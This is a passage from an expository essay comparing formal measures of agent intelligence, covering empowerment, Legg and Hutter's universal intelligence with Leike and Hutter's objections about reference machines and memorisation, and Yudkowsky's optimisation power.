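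Empowerment is harder to use in the same way, because replacing $V^\pi_\mu$ with potential empowerment removes the agent from the formula and makes the sum the same for every policy.

Effective empowerment depends on the policy, but no reward can reproduce it. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the start to decide which of two policies to follow. Its expected reward must be the average of the two policies' expected rewards. If one policy always turns a lamp on and the other always turns it off, each has an effective empowerment of zero, but the agent that tosses a coin has 1 bit, which isn't their average. The rewards researchers use to train agents for effective empowerment avoid this problem only because they depend on the agent's own action probabilities, so the environment can't determine these rewards from what happened.

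An environment could instead reward the agent for each state it visits, in proportion to that state's potential empowerment. This fits the formula, but it measures how well an agent seeks empowerment, which is again a single goal. A prisoner who talked her way out of jail would score well, while an expert who used up her options to finish a valuable piece of work would score lower for doing so.

A better alternative is to name a random outcome in each environment and reward the agent for bringing it about. The score is then the agent's average success rate. An agent with high success at many incompatible goals must have some effective empowerment, but empowerment doesn't guarantee such success, so it is at most a consequence of this kind of intelligence.

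### Objections to universal intelligence

If loss and fitness are special cases of universal intelligence, its problems matter for them too. One problem is the choice of reference machine, the computer used to measure how simple each environment is by the length of its shortest program. Legg and Hutter note that switching machines changes this length by at most a constant, which should be small for reasonable machines.

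Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a small constant can overturn the ranking of agents. They construct an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings none. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that makes a definite first choice scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. All other environments keep about a thousandth of their weight, which corresponds to only 10 more bits of program length.

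AIXI, the best agent by one machine's weights, can score close to the bottom by another's. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy a computer can follow, including one that does nothing, some machine's weights rank it almost at the top. Experience may not correct an agent's bad starting beliefs. If an agent strongly believes that any departure from a certain routine will end all reward, and the routine gives reasonably good reward, the agent never departs from it and never learns that the belief was false.

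Pure prediction is less sensitive to the choice of machine, because the forecast does not affect the next symbol. An ideal predictor built for one machine makes only a limited number of additional errors when the data come from a program that is short on another. This is an advantage of loss over universal intelligence, although the ranking of two ordinary predictors can still depend on the weights.

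Insisting on a natural machine doesn't yet solve this problem, because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of one. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the weights do not converge. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on a standard one still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Weights that treat high and low rewards symmetrically give an agent that acts at random a score of exactly 1/2, but they don't determine the order of the other agents.

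Dependence on the choice of weights is a serious problem for any claim to have found the one true scale of intelligence, but less so for comparing agents on a stated set of environments, where anyone who disagrees with the weights can propose others. IQ scores also depend on which questions the test designers choose.

Another objection is that universal intelligence counts indifference to the reward as a lack of ability. The agent always tries to maximise the same reward signal, so Legg and Hutter concede that "in a sense its goal is fixed". Environments can attach that signal to any task, as a trainer does with treats, but a dog that doesn't care for treats may be as clever as one that does.

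An agent that always tried to minimise its reward would have the lowest score of all, even though it would need the same skill as AIXI, since swapping high and low rewards turns one task into the other. A practical test can reduce this problem by using rewards that the agent is known to want. If the agent's goals are unknown, the tester would first have to discover them.

Universal intelligence cannot be computed, so a test can only approximate it by running an agent in a finite number of environments. This brings back the problem of memorisation, because an agent that has already seen all of those environments can store the answers.

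Leike and Hutter prove that a table of stored answers can score well even under the full definition, if the definition discounts later rewards. A system can score as close to AIXI as one likes by copying AIXI's choices for enough steps, whatever it does afterwards. In practice, the table would be too large to build. Suppose there are four possible observations per step and each reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before. To guarantee a score within 0.01 of AIXI's, the table would have to cover 90 steps and would need about 5 × 10⁵³ entries, thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Nobody could fill it in either, because AIXI's choices are not computable. However, a table that covers a short public test is easy to build.

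### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores an agent by how small a target it hits. The calculation needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and a way of counting or weighting the outcomes. One finds the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and takes the logarithm:

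$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good}}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes has an optimisation power of 10 bits, one that achieves the 512th best has 1 bit, and one that ends up with the worst has zero. If each agent can choose freely among the 1,024 outcomes, all three have 10 bits of empowerment. Optimisation power therefore distinguishes success from consistent failure, which mutual information can't do. An agent also gains no optimisation power from irrelevant control, because it scores zero whatever it does if it likes all the outcomes equally.

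Luck slightly inflates the score. An agent that gets a random outcome from a long list averages about 1.4 bits, because the outcome is sometimes near the top. An agent's score on one occasion is therefore weak evidence of its ability, and one would have to average over many occasions.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, which is the same billionaire problem that empowerment has. Yudkowsky answered that he doesn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in any one domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which combines averaging over environments with dividing by resources. This is a better definition than the raw score, but it's still difficult to decide which domains and resources to count.

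Another comment pointed out that optimisation power doesn't account for how hard the target is to find. Suppose one agent climbs the only hill in a landscape, and another finds the highest of a thousand hills. If the landscapes are the same size and the summits are equally rare, both agents have the same optimisation power. But the first could succeed by always walking uphill, while the second had to avoid getting stuck on a lower hill. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't trying to measure effort, since a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be easy for another.

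Optimisation power differs from empowerment mainly in needing a preference ordering, and choosing that ordering after seeing the outcome can make the score meaningless. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and had 30 bits of optimisation power. Yudkowsky's answer is to also count the bits needed to describe the mind's preferences. A wish for an arbitrary sequence takes about 30 bits to describe, so the supposed mind explains nothing. A wish for 30 heads takes far fewer, so if 30 heads come up, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody wanted them.
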